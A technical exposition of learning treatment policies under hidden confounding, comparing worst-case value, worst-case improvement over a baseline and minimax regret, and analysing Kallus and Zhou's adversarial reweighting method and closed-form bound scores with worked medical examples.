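Choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome is called maximin, a criterion decision theorists associate with Abraham Wald, who developed statistical decision theory. It suits someone who needs the outcome to stay above a certain level, and Hess and colleagues use it as their main objective. Under maximin, the best policy treats group $x$ when the lowest possible outcome with treatment, $m_1^-(x)$, is higher than the lowest possible outcome without it, $m_0^-(x)$.

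The highest *worst-case improvement* measures each policy against a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_P\;\big[V_P(\pi)-V_P(\pi_0)\big].$$

Kallus and Zhou defend this criterion on the ground that a policy which might harm patients more than the current standard of care is an unacceptable replacement for it. Keeping the baseline guarantees an improvement of exactly zero, so the criterion never selects a policy that could do worse, provided that the baseline is among the options. If the baseline is to treat nobody, the best policy treats only where $m_1^-(x) > m_0^+(x)$, where $m_0^+$ is the highest possible mean outcome without treatment. (Kallus and Zhou call their criterion minimax regret, but they measure regret against the baseline, and in losses.)

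*Minimax regret* in the usual sense compares a policy with the best available policy for the population in question, and makes the largest possible shortfall as small as it can be:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_P\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V_P(\pi')-V_P(\pi)\Big].$$

Minimax regret goes back to Leonard Savage in 1951, and Manski, the econometrician Jörg Stoye and others developed it for treatment choice. Its appeal is that it counts a missed benefit as a loss, just as it does a harm.

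The solution often treats only some of the people in a group. Let $\tau^-(x)=m_1^-(x)-m_0^+(x)$ be the lowest possible effect of treatment and $\tau^+(x)=m_1^+(x)-m_0^-(x)$ the highest, and suppose that zero lies between them. If the policy treats a share $p$ of the group, it can forgo a benefit of up to $(1-p)\,\tau^+$ or cause a harm of up to $-p\,\tau^-$. The larger of these two losses is smallest when they are equal, which gives

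$$p=\frac{\tau^+}{\tau^+-\tau^-},\qquad \text{largest regret}=\frac{-\tau^+\tau^-}{\tau^+-\tau^-}.$$

If zero lies outside the bounds, the sign of the effect is known and the policy treats either everyone in the group or nobody.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives all three solutions for the marginal sensitivity model. The formulas above assume that treatment can be chosen separately for each group. If the policy has to take a simple form, such as a short decision tree, Jin and colleagues measure regret against the best policy of the same kind.

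### The decisions in the running example

At Λ = 2, the three criteria lead to different policies. Maximising worst-case value means treating everyone, because the worst-case value is 0.55 if everyone is treated and 0.375 if nobody is. Maximising worst-case improvement over treating nobody means leaving everyone untreated, because the effect could be as low as −0.075. Minimising the maximum regret means treating a share of 0.40/0.475, or about 84%, which limits regret to 0.063.

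The improvement criterion changes its answer as Λ grows. Of the treated patients, 30% did not recover. Under treatment, up to Λ times that share of the untreated patients might also have failed to recover, so their recovery rate could have been as low as 1 − 0.3Λ. The lowest recovery rate for the whole group under treatment is therefore

$$0.5\times0.7+0.5\,(1-0.3\Lambda)=0.85-0.15\Lambda .$$

This holds up to Λ = 7/3. Beyond that, the model's lower limit on how common recoveries can be takes over. By similar reasoning, the highest recovery rate without treatment is 0.75 − 0.25/Λ. Subtracting gives the lowest possible effect:

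$$\tau^-=0.10-0.15\Lambda+\frac{0.25}{\Lambda}\qquad\text{for } 1\le\Lambda\le 7/3 .$$

The worst-case benefit of treatment reaches zero at the critical value, Λ = 5/3, and is negative for every larger Λ. This value is the ratio of the two observed failure rates, 50% without treatment and 30% with it. A confounder of that strength could explain the whole difference between the two groups, so the treatment might do nothing.

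| Λ | Highest worst-case value | Highest worst-case improvement over treating nobody | Minimax regret | Largest regret under the minimax-regret policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Treat everyone | Treat everyone | Treat everyone | 0 |
| 2 | Treat everyone | Treat nobody | Treat 84% | 0.063 |
| 4 | Treat everyone | Treat nobody | Treat 67% | 0.167 |
| No limit | Treat everyone | Treat nobody | Treat 60% | 0.24 |

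Suppose fitness was the hidden confounder, so that treatment lowers recovery from 0.65 to 0.55, and the analyst correctly assumed Λ = 4. Maximizing worst-case value would still lead to treating everyone. Recovery would be above the guaranteed 0.44, but 0.10 lower than if no one were treated. Maximizing worst-case improvement would lead to the right choice, which is to treat no one. Minimax regret would lead to treating two-thirds of patients, which would lower recovery by 0.067 compared with treating no one.

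But if there was no hidden confounding, the policy chosen by worst-case improvement would miss the whole benefit of 0.20, and the policy chosen by minimax regret would again lose 0.067.

Someone willing to assign probabilities to the possible effects could maximize the expected outcome instead of guarding against a worst case. If they considered every effect between −0.075 and +0.40 equally likely, the average would be about +0.16, and they would treat everyone. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) notes that this Bayesian approach, maximin and minimax regret generally give different answers under partial identification. However, the records contain no information about which of the possible effects are more likely, so the probabilities have to come from elsewhere.

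### Why the baseline matters

Without hidden confounding, the baseline doesn't affect which policy is best, because subtracting its fixed value from every policy's value leaves their ranking unchanged. Kallus and Zhou point out that the baseline can affect the ranking once the analyst compares policies by their worst case.

Write $\pi(x)$ for the probability that the policy treats someone with features $x$. For a single person, the difference between the expected outcomes under the two policies is

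$$\big(\pi(x)-\pi_0(x)\big)\,\big(Y(1)-Y(0)\big).$$

Where the policies agree, the first factor is zero. The person's outcome may be highly uncertain, but it is the same under both policies and cancels. Hidden confounding therefore matters only for people whom the new policy would treat differently. Jin and colleagues use this to derive the sharp worst-case improvement over any baseline:

$$\Delta^-(\pi,\pi_0)=E\Big[\tau^-(X)\,\big(\pi(X)-\pi_0(X)\big)_+-\tau^+(X)\,\big(\pi_0(X)-\pi(X)\big)_+\Big],$$

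where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. Where the new policy treats more people than the baseline, the worst case is that treatment has its lowest possible effect. Where it treats fewer, the worst case is that treatment has its highest possible effect.

The best policy by this measure treats where the effect is certainly positive, withholds treatment where it is certainly negative, and otherwise follows the baseline. In the running example at Λ = 2, it would follow the baseline for every patient, whether the baseline was to treat no one, treat everyone, or toss a coin for each patient. The analyst would have the same records and the same Λ in all three cases.

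### Are the value and improvement criteria equivalent?

Hess and colleagues define the best policy by its worst-case value, then restate the definition in terms of improvement over a baseline and call the two versions equivalent. The running example shows that they are not. At Λ = 2, treating everyone has the best worst-case value, but if the baseline is treating nobody, the policy with the best worst-case improvement is the baseline itself.

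The equivalence does hold for the bound that Hess and colleagues go on to use. With their losses converted to gains, it is

$$V^-(\pi)-V^+(\pi_0),$$

the lowest possible value of the new policy minus the highest possible value of the baseline. The baseline term doesn't depend on π, so the policy that maximizes this difference is also the one that maximizes $V^-(\pi)$. But the bound takes the two values from populations that may be incompatible with each other. If the new policy is the same as the baseline, the true difference is zero in every population. For treating nobody compared with treating nobody, the bound is 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25.

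| New policy, compared with treating nobody (Λ = 2) | Separate bound | Sharp bound |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Treat nobody | −0.25 | 0 |

The separate bound ranks treating everyone first because it counts uncertainty about the baseline that cancels out. Hess and colleagues present it only as an upper bound on the loss, which it is, and do not claim that it is sharp. If it shows a gain, the new policy improves on the baseline, provided the assumed limit on hidden confounding holds.

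However, the separate bound can miss real improvements. Suppose we add a second group of 1,000 patients to the 1,000 in the example, and treatment is certain to raise recovery in this new group by at least 0.10. Treating only the second group then raises average recovery by at least 0.05 compared with treating nobody. The separate bound is (0.10 − 0.25)/2 = −0.075, which allows for a loss even though the policy changes nothing for the first group.

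Jin and colleagues give a separate formula for each criterion. Both formulas compare the lowest possible outcome with treatment, $m_1^-(x)$, to a threshold. The threshold is the lowest possible outcome without treatment for worst-case value, and the highest for worst-case improvement over treating nobody. The two thresholds differ by the width of the range for the untreated outcome, which is 0.25 in the running example at Λ = 2. The criteria are certain to agree only when that width is zero, as it is without hidden confounding.

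In their experiments, Hess and colleagues found that Kallus and Zhou's method quickly returned to the baseline as the assumed limit grew, while their own method did not. They attribute this to the older method only bounding regret against a baseline. That explanation would fail if the two objectives were equivalent, so it also suggests that they are not.

The criteria do coincide when the baseline is existing practice, which means leaving the decisions to whoever made them before. The average outcome under existing practice was recorded, so its value is known however strong the confounding was. In the running example it is 0.60, because 600 of the 1,000 patients recovered. Treating everyone guarantees more than that only if Λ is below 5/3. No rule based on recorded features can reproduce existing practice exactly, because the doctors also acted on things they saw but did not record.

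Jin and colleagues add this option to their framework, letting people choose for themselves as they did in the data. They applied the framework to a study of a US job-training programme, using worst-case value as the criterion. At Λ = 1, the learned policy made training compulsory for 93.5% of applicants and excluded the rest. At Λ = 1.5, it let 98.5% of applicants decide for themselves. The value criterion can therefore also favour the status quo when the status quo is an option with a known result.

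### Objections to each criterion

A policy's worst-case value does not depend on what the alternatives might yield. Jin and colleagues note that comparing two lower bounds gives no information about the size of the treatment effect. In the running example, maximizing worst-case value means treating at every Λ, even when the effect could be anywhere from −0.40 to +0.60. The principle "do no harm", which *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* associates with worst-case value, fits worst-case improvement better, because a policy with a high guaranteed recovery rate can still harm people who would have done better untreated.

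The criterion also tends to favour whichever treatment was common in the past, because the outcomes of a rare treatment are mostly unseen, which makes its lower bound low. Suppose the doctors had treated one patient in ten instead of half, with the same recovery rates of 70% and 50%. At Λ = 2, the guaranteed recovery rate would be 0.43 with treatment and 0.475 without, so the best policy under this criterion would be to treat nobody. The critical value of the improvement criterion would still be 5/3.

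These objections are weaker when there is no natural baseline, as in a choice between two established drugs, or when a result below some minimum would be disastrous whatever the alternative.

Critics say that maximizing worst-case improvement entrenches the status quo. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a strong version of this claim, which they trace to Savage and to earlier work by Manski. In their main example, the payoff of the status quo is known, so maximizing worst-case improvement is equivalent to maximizing worst-case value. A policymaker who guards against the worst case over every situation considered possible before seeing the data will keep the status quo whatever the data turn out to be.

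Methods based on the marginal sensitivity model avoid that extreme result because they limit the worst case to populations that match the records. In the running example, the records justify treating everyone at Λ = 1.5.

Kallus and Zhou reply that they favor the baseline deliberately, because the standard of care usually rests on earlier evidence. This is a good reason when such evidence exists. But the preference would not have helped a clinic in the 1990s that prescribed hormones to prevent heart disease as standard practice. Under this criterion, the clinic would have kept prescribing them until the data showed that stopping was better under every allowed pattern of confounding.

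Minimax regret may require choosing by lottery which patients to treat among those whose records look the same, and Montiel Olea and colleagues accept that many policymakers would be reluctant to do this. Changing the measure of regret may not avoid this problem. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) penalizes large regrets more than proportionately and still derives rules that treat only a fraction of people.

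A decision-maker can rule out lotteries and choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. Jin and colleagues show that this means treating whenever $\tau^+ + \tau^-$ is positive. In the running example at Λ = 2, everyone would then receive treatment, and the largest possible regret would rise only from 0.063 with a lottery to 0.075 without one. With no limit on confounding, it would rise from 0.24 to 0.40, so the lottery gives more protection when the bounds are wide. A lottery also produces randomized data, which can eventually show which option is better.

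Sampling error can make a deliberate lottery unnecessary. In Montiel Olea and colleagues' main example, a policymaker has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries, and the effect at home may differ from the effect in the most similar country by at most $k$. If $k$ is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, the minimax-regret rule adopts or rejects the policy outright, according to the sign of a weighted average of the estimates. Manski explains that no separate lottery is needed in such cases because a decision based on sample data is already random before the data arrive.

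If $k$ is larger, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and they can recommend different actions for the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest the one that randomizes least often. In their example, it rejects the policy if the estimate $\hat y$ from the most similar country is below −ρ, adopts it if $\hat y$ is above ρ, and in between applies it to a share

$$\frac{\hat y+\rho}{2\rho}$$

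of the population. The cut-off ρ is smaller than $k$, so the rule randomizes only when the estimated bounds include effects of both signs, and not always then. An older minimax-regret rule for the same problem randomizes for every possible estimate. More data of the same kind reduce σ but not $k$, so with a large confounded dataset the need to randomize remains.

### Different criteria for different people

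*Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) compares these criteria as attitudes to risk. A pessimist maximizes the worst-case value, an optimist maximizes the best-case value, and an "opportunist" minimizes the largest regret. Cui's rule for healthcare keeps the standard of care unless the lower bound on the effect is positive, which maximizes the worst-case improvement over that standard. Cui concludes that under partial identification, a policy can be optimal only relative to a criterion.

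The criterion therefore need not be the same for everyone. Cui proposes asking people about their attitude to risk and using the answer together with their recorded features. The answer would matter only for people whose effect bounds include zero, because all the criteria agree for everyone else. For a patient in the running example at Λ = 2, an analyst would have to show the range of recovery rates with and without treatment as well as the range for the effect, because pessimists and optimists need the recovery rates.

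Cui also warns that splitting people into finer groups can make decisions worse. In an invented example, treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.20 in each of two equally large groups, but the analyst has only bounds from an instrumental variable (a factor that influences who gets treatment and affects the outcome only through treatment). Cui's numbers imply bounds of about −0.293 to +0.307 in one group and −0.302 to +0.298 in the other. An opportunist who must choose outright treats the first group and not the second. If the same person ignored the groups, they would correctly treat everyone, because the upper bound for the whole population is slightly larger in size than the lower one.

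The mistake comes from basing a firm decision on a difference of 0.004 between two very wide bounds. With a lottery, the opportunist would treat about 51% of the first group and 50% of the second, which reflects how little can be learned from the bounds.

As a remedy, Cui suggests starting with an ordinary analysis that assumes no hidden confounding and changing its decisions only where the bounds contradict them. This is worst-case improvement with the ordinary analysis as the baseline. Cui tried it on data from 3,010 young men, deciding who should continue their education beyond high school to raise their earnings. The bounds reversed 53 decisions, 45 in favour of more education and 8 against. For most of the others, the bounds included zero, so those decisions still rested on the assumption of no hidden confounding.

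## Learning a policy by searching for the worst weights

Kallus and Zhou developed a method for optimizing worst-case improvement over a baseline by treating it as a game between a learner and an imagined adversary. The learner proposes a policy. The adversary then picks a weight for each past patient, within the limits set by Λ, to make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the baseline. The learner adjusts the policy to do better under those weights, and the two take turns until the learner can gain no more.

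The adversary represents the hidden confounder. The true weights are unknown, but if they lie within the limits, a policy that beats the baseline under the worst allowed weights also beats it under the true ones, apart from sampling error. Kallus and Zhou treat outcomes as losses, so the signs in the formulas below are the reverse of theirs.

### The objective

For patient $i$, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the smallest and largest weights that Λ allows. The estimated improvement of a policy π over the baseline $\pi_0$, for a given choice of weights $W$, is

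$$\hat G(\pi;W)=\sum_t \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} W_i\,r_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} W_i},\qquad r_i=\big(\pi(T_i\mid X_i)-\pi_0(T_i\mid X_i)\big)\,Y_i .$$

The score $r_i$ is the patient's outcome multiplied by the change in how often people with those features would get the treatment that the patient got. It is zero where the new policy and the baseline agree. The learner looks for the policy with the highest worst case:

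$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\hat L(\pi),\qquad \hat L(\pi)=\min_{a_i\le W_i\le b_i}\hat G(\pi;W),$$

where Π is the set of policies under consideration, such as all logistic rules.

Because of the denominators, doubling every weight in a treatment arm doesn't change the estimate, so the adversary can only alter how much each patient counts relative to others in the same arm. The journal version introduced this separate normalization for each arm, which also allowed the method to handle more than two treatments. The 2018 conference paper by Kallus and Zhou used a different normalization.

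### The adversary's move

The adversary can deal with each arm separately. Within an arm, the objective is a ratio, which is awkward to minimize directly. Dividing every weight by the arm's total removes the ratio. With $\psi=1/\sum_i W_i$ and $w_i=\psi W_i$, the problem becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly:

$$\min_{\psi\ge 0,\;w}\;\sum_i r_i w_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\qquad \psi a_i\le w_i\le \psi b_i .$$

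There is also a shortcut. As in Zhao and colleagues' method, it is enough to sort the patients and find one cut-off, with the largest weights below it and the smallest above. But the adversary sorts by score instead of by outcome, so the order depends on the policy, and a good outcome can count for a policy or against it. If the $k$ lowest scores get the largest weights, the average is

$$\lambda(k)=\frac{\sum_{i\le k} b_{(i)}r_{(i)}+\sum_{i>k} a_{(i)}r_{(i)}}{\sum_{i\le k} b_{(i)}+\sum_{i>k} a_{(i)}},$$

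where $(i)$ denotes the patient with the $i$-th lowest score. The worst case is the smallest λ(k). As $k$ grows, λ(k) first falls and then rises, so a program can find the minimum without trying every cut-off.

For an example small enough to do by hand, take eight patients, four young and four old, and suppose that half of each group received the treatment. All the nominal propensities are 0.5, so at Λ = 2 every weight lies between 1.5 and 3. The outcome is a health score, the baseline is to treat nobody, and the learner proposes to treat the young. These are the four treated patients:

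| Treated patient | Group | Health score | $r_i$ | Worst-case weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Young | 9 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | Young | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | Old | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| D | Old | 2 | 0 | 3 |

With equal weights, the average of $r_i$ is 3. Giving the largest weight to only the lowest score reduces the average to 2.4, and giving it to the two lowest scores reduces it to 18/9 = 2.0. Giving it to patient B as well would raise the average to 2.14, so the adversary stops at the two lowest scores.

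The two untreated young patients had health scores of 5 and 3. The new policy would treat such people, so their values of $r_i$ are −5 and −3, while the untreated old patients again have zero. The adversary gives the young patients weight 3 and the old ones 1.5, which lowers this arm's average from −2 to −24/9, or −2.67. The estimated improvement was 3 − 2 = +1 with equal weights, but in the worst case it is 2 − 2.67 = −0.67, so the policy fails the test.

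### The learner's reply

Suppose the learner can only choose the probability $p$ of treating a young patient. The worst-case improvement is then −0.67$p$, so the learner maximizes it by setting $p$ to zero, which is the baseline.

Real policies have more parameters. In a logistic policy, for instance, the probability of treatment is a smooth function of a weighted sum of the features, and θ is the list of those coefficients. Kallus and Zhou's loop starts from some θ and repeats four steps:

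1. Compute every $r_i$ under the current policy.
2. Sort the scores in each arm and find the worst weights.
3. Hold those weights fixed and compute the direction in which the estimated improvement rises fastest,

$$g=\sum_i \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j:\,T_j=T_i}W_j}\;Y_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(T_i\mid X_i).$$

4. Move θ a short way in that direction, taking smaller steps as the rounds go on.

The third step can hold the weights fixed because a tiny change in θ changes the worst case at the same rate as it would if the adversary did not respond, except where two sets of weights are equally bad. At those points the worst case has a kink, and $g$ is one of several valid slopes, called subgradients.

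The loop can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even though a better policy exists. In their simulations, Kallus and Zhou ran it from 15 random starting points, kept the policy with the best worst case, and returned the baseline if even that policy might do harm. For several values of Λ, an analyst can also start each search from the solution for the previous value. Kallus and Zhou found that this made the results more stable.

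Decision trees need another approach, because moving a patient from one branch to another changes the objective in a jump, leaving no slope to follow. Linear-programming duality turns the adversary's minimization into a maximization with the same value. The learner's problem is also a maximization, so a solver can handle the two together as a single mixed-integer program. Its yes-or-no variables record which feature each branch uses and which leaf each patient reaches. Given enough time, the solver finds the best tree of the chosen depth, but with 10,000 patients and eight leaves, the leaf assignments alone need 80,000 of these variables. Kallus and Zhou therefore start the solver from a tree that they grow greedily, one split at a time.

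### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem limits the harm that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ can do. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi_0)\;\ge\;\hat L(\hat\pi)-\frac{BK+3}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{2\log\!\big(\max(8m,20)/\delta\big)}{n}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of records and $m$ the number of treatments, and the other symbols come from the theorem's conditions:

- Outcomes must lie between $-B$ and $B$.
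- Every true propensity must be at least ν. The nominal propensities and Λ together imply such a floor.
- The set of policies must have limited flexibility, which determines the constant $K$. With two treatments and $d$ features, the relevant measure of flexibility is at most $d+1$ for logistic policies.
- The true weights must lie within the assumed limits, so Λ must be large enough.

If the baseline is one of the available policies, the best worst case $\hat L(\hat\pi)$ is never negative. The learned policy can then be worse than the baseline by at most the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If $\hat L(\hat\pi)$ is larger than that term, the learned policy improves on the baseline.

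The proof has two steps. First, under the true weights, the estimated improvement is close to the real one for every policy in the set at once. Second, the adversary's minimum cannot be higher than the estimate under the true weights, because the adversary could choose those weights. Both steps hold for any policy in the set, so the inequality holds even if the loop stops before finding the best one.

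The formula's constants are too large for it to be much use as a safety certificate. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, ν is 0.1 and δ is 5%, it would take more than a million records to bring the last term below 0.1, even if $K$ were zero. Actual sampling errors are usually much smaller than such bounds, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how fast the term shrinks as the number of records grows.

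The second theorem concerns how good the learned policy is. Let $L(\pi)$ be the value that $\hat L(\pi)$ would take with unlimited data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}L(\pi)-C\sqrt{\frac{\log(15m/\delta)}{n}},$$

$$C=36\Big(12+\frac1\nu\Big)\Big(BK+\frac{\Lambda-1/\Lambda}{\nu}\,(K+B+m)\Big).$$

The worst case of the learned policy therefore approaches the best worst case of any policy in the set, though more slowly when Λ is large. Unlike the first theorem, this one assumes that the computer finds the policy with the highest $\hat L$.

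### Why the proof needs the cut-off

For the second theorem, the estimated worst case has to be close to the true worst case for all policies at once. Sample averages can be far from population averages for some allowed weight functions, so the obvious proof, which needs them to be close for every allowed function, fails. Suppose the features are continuous, so no two patients have the same ones. For any dataset, one allowed function gives the largest weight to the patients in it and the smallest to everyone else. The average weight is then as high as possible in the sample and as low as possible in the population. More data do not narrow the gap, because every dataset has such a function.

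The sorting result rules such functions out because the worst weights can only switch from large to small as $r_i$ increases. There are $2^n$ ways to assign a large or small weight to each of $n$ patients, but only $n+1$ places to cut a sorted list. With so few possibilities, sample averages converge for all of them together. The order of the list changes with the policy, which is one reason the set of policies must also be limited. The first theorem doesn't require this argument because the true weights do not depend on the sample.

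### A budget for the adversary

The adversary can push every patient's weight to its limit at once. Kallus and Zhou consider this plausible when people choose their own treatment, since a hidden motive could affect everyone. In other settings the worry may be about exceptions, such as a few patients with an unrecorded risk factor. For these cases they add a cap on the average distance between the weights and their nominal values $\tilde W_i=1/\tilde e_{T_i}(X_i)$:

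$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i:\,T_i=t}\big|W_i-\tilde W_i\big|\;\le\; c_t ,$$

where $n_t$ is the number of patients who received treatment $t$. They suggest setting $c_t$ to a fraction ρ of the largest average distance that Λ would allow by itself.

In the example, each weight can move by at most 1 from its nominal value of 2. With ρ = 0.25, the four weights in each arm can move by a total of 1. In the treated arm, the adversary lowers patient A's weight to 1.5 and uses the remaining 0.5 to raise the old patients' weights, which gives an average of 2.44. In the untreated arm, its best choice is to raise the weight of the young patient who scored 5, which gives an average of −2.33. The worst-case improvement is +0.10, so the policy passes. With ρ = 0.5, the worst-case improvement is −0.46, and the policy fails again.

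So the decision can depend on ρ, and the data are no more informative about ρ than about Λ. The budgeted version has a guarantee similar to the second theorem's, with additional terms that grow when the budget is very small. Its linear program cannot be solved by sorting, so every step of the loop needs a solver.

### Is the bound sharp?

Kallus and Zhou call the interval between the worst and best possible improvement sharp. Their proof shows that allowed weights can produce every value in the interval. Sharpness also requires that each of those weights could come from a population that matches the records, and their proof does not show this.

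The adversary's weights in the example don't match the records, which show that half of the patients are young. Young patients have 3 of the total weight of 9 in the treated arm, as if a third of the population were young, and 6 of 9 in the untreated arm, as if two-thirds were. The old patients add nothing to the numerator, because the policy changes nothing for them, but their weights still count in the denominator, and the adversary uses them to dilute the benefit for the young.

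Because the true weights balance every recorded feature, those in each age group must add up to 4 in each treatment arm.

| Condition on the weights (Λ = 2) | Treated arm | Untreated arm | Worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within their limits, then normalized | 2.00 | −2.67 | −0.67 |
| Also total 8 in each arm | 2.25 | −2.63 | −0.38 |
| Also total 4 for each age group in each arm | 2.63 | −2.13 | +0.50 |

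The sharp bound guarantees a gain of 0.50, but the learner rejects the policy when it uses Kallus and Zhou's bound. The bounds differ partly because normalization can take weights outside their limits. Rescaling the treated arm's weights to total 8 lowers the smallest ones to 1.33, below the minimum of 1.5 for Λ = 2.

The looser bound also depends on where the outcome scale starts. Adding 100 points to every health score changes no treatment effect, and the sharp bound stays at +0.50. Kallus and Zhou's bound falls from −0.67 to −34, because the adversary can overstate or understate the share of young people, and that error is now multiplied by much larger scores. An analyst using the method on an outcome such as blood pressure should at least subtract a typical value first.

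Later authors mostly agree that the bound is loose. Ishikawa and He (2023), in *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference*, classify constraints that apply only to a whole arm as a relaxation, and prove that constraints within each group of similar people are strictly tighter. Jin and colleagues also call the bound loose and say it makes the learned policies too conservative. Hess and colleagues list Kallus and Zhou's bounds as not sharp in their comparison of methods, but in their supplement they accept that the interval for improvement over a baseline is sharp and object only that it does not give a sharp interval for the policy's value. The example shows that the interval for improvement is not sharp either.

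For the average outcome under one treatment, Dorn and Guo found that arm-level normalization can give a sharp bound only if the quantiles of the outcome do not vary with the recorded features at all, a condition they regard as pathological. A personalized policy is even less likely to meet this condition, because its scores $r_i$ are zero for some groups and not for others, so they vary with the features even if the outcomes do not.

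The first theorem still holds despite this looseness, because the adversary can still choose the true weights and the method errs only on the side of caution. The second theorem is weaker, because as data accumulate, the method approaches the policy that is best against a set of populations that includes impossible ones. In the example, the method would stay with the baseline no matter how many patients with the same pattern of outcomes were added to the dataset.

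Ishikawa and He keep the search over weights but add the missing constraints, which they approximate with kernel methods. Kernel methods describe a flexible function by how similar the data points are. Ishikawa and He prove that the worst-case performance of the learned policies approaches the best available as the amount of data grows. Ishikawa and colleagues later rewrote the estimate as the minimization of an average loss, which let them prove such results with standard techniques.

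### Unstable weights and estimated propensities

A tighter set of weights does not remove the sampling noise from large weights. If only one person in a hundred with certain features received a treatment, the adversary can choose any weight from 50.5 to 199 for each such patient at Λ = 2, and a few of these patients can dominate the estimate for that treatment arm.

Hess and colleagues add that errors in a few propensities can move the single cut-off and so change other patients' weights. This problem seems minor, because the patients who change sides when the cut-off moves slightly have scores close to the arm's worst-case average, so changing their weights hardly affects that average. Errors in the large weights themselves matter more.

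In one of their simulations, Hess and colleagues increased the number of treatments while keeping Λ at its correct value of 5. Propensities become harder to estimate when there are more treatments, and Kallus and Zhou's method fell back to the baseline. Hess and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimated propensities. But the loose bound would also push the policy toward the baseline, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

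The theorems above take the nominal propensities as known. Kallus and Zhou also work out what happens when the analyst has to estimate them. For any policy, the estimated worst case changes by at most

$$2B\Big(\Lambda+\frac1\Lambda\Big)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left|\frac{1}{\hat e_{T_i}(X_i)}-\frac{1}{\tilde e_{T_i}(X_i)}\right| ,$$

where $\hat e$ is the estimate, and the guarantees weaken by up to twice this amount. With $B = 1$ and Λ = 2, the factor in front of the average is 5. Estimating every propensity as 0.52 when it is 0.50 could then shift the worst case by 0.38. An estimate of 0.12 in place of 0.10 could shift it by more than 8, which is no guarantee at all for outcomes between −1 and 1.

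The 1/√n rate holds only if the errors in the estimated propensities shrink at least that fast. A logistic regression meets this requirement if its form is correct, but Jin and colleagues point out that many popular machine-learning methods, such as random forests and the lasso, do not. They also object that the optimization is slow and works only for smooth policies. This overlooks the decision-tree version, which does not need smooth policies, although the integer programming it uses is also slow. Kallus and Zhou left for future research a guarantee that tolerates slower propensity estimates and a version that combines the weights with a regression model of the outcomes.

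## Learning a policy from closed-form bounds

In Kallus and Zhou's method, the adversary has to choose new weights every time the learner changes the policy. The closed form for the worst case makes this unnecessary. The worst mean outcome for each treatment and group, $m_t^-(x)$, depends on the records and on Λ but not on the policy, so an analyst can estimate it once, before considering any policy. The analyst gives each person $i$ a pessimistic score $s_{t,i}$ for each treatment $t$, including treatments the person did not receive, and then looks for the policy with the best average score:

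$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_t \pi(t\mid X_i)\,s_{t,i}.$$

Policy learning without hidden confounding has the same form, so the same software can solve both problems.

### Building the scores

The scores require three fitted functions for each treatment $t$:

- the nominal propensity, $\hat e_t(x)$;
- the quantile $\hat q_t(x)$ at level $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of the outcomes of people with features $x$ who received $t$;
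- the worst mean outcome under $t$ among people with features $x$ who did not receive it, $\hat\omega_t(x)$.

For continuous outcomes, Dorn and colleagues recommend fitting the quantile first and using it to transform the outcomes of the people who received $t$:

$$H_t=\begin{cases}\hat q_t(X)-\Lambda\,\big(\hat q_t(X)-Y\big) & \text{if } Y<\hat q_t(X),\\[2pt] \hat q_t(X)+\big(Y-\hat q_t(X)\big)/\Lambda & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

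The transformation stretches shortfalls below the quantile by a factor of Λ and shrinks gains above it by the same factor. If the quantile is right, the mean of $H_t$ at each $x$ is the worst mean for those who missed the treatment, so an ordinary regression of $H_t$ on the features estimates $\omega_t$. The score is then

$$s_t=\mathbf 1\{T=t\}\,Y+\mathbf 1\{T\neq t\}\,\hat\omega_t(X)+\mathbf 1\{T=t\}\,\frac{1-\hat e_t(X)}{\hat e_t(X)}\,\big(H_t-\hat\omega_t(X)\big).$$

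People who received $t$ contribute their recorded outcome, and everyone else contributes the worst-case prediction. To correct the predictions, the last term multiplies the regression's error for each person who received $t$ by the number of similar people without $t$ whom that person represents. At Λ = 1, $H_t$ equals $Y$, and the score becomes the standard "doubly robust" score, which combines inverse propensity weighting with an outcome regression.

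In the running example at Λ = 2, the quantile for the treated patients is 1, so $H_1$ is 1 for those who recovered and −1 for those who did not. Its mean is 0.40, as before. The same steps with the upper quantile give the highest possible outcomes.

| Patients | Treat, lowest | Do not treat, lowest | Do not treat, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered (350) | 1.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Treated, did not recover (150) | −1.40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
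| Untreated, recovered (250) | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Untreated, did not recover (250) | 0.40 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

A patient cannot have a recovery rate of −1.40, so the scores are meaningful only when averaged. Their averages match the closed-form bounds.

With real data, the analyst should not fit the functions and compute the scores on the same people, because a flexible model also fits the noise in its training records. Dorn and colleagues therefore use *cross-fitting*:

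1. Divide the records into several parts and set one aside.
2. Fit the propensities, the quantiles and the regression of $H_t$ on the other parts.
3. Compute scores for the people in the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each part in turn, until everyone has scores.

### Errors that cancel

The correction term makes the estimate much less sensitive to poor predictions. For a given fitted quantile, the error that remains in the average score for treatment $t$ is

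$$E\left[\frac{\tilde e_t(X)-\hat e_t(X)}{\hat e_t(X)}\,\big(\omega_t(X)-\hat\omega_t(X)\big)\right],$$

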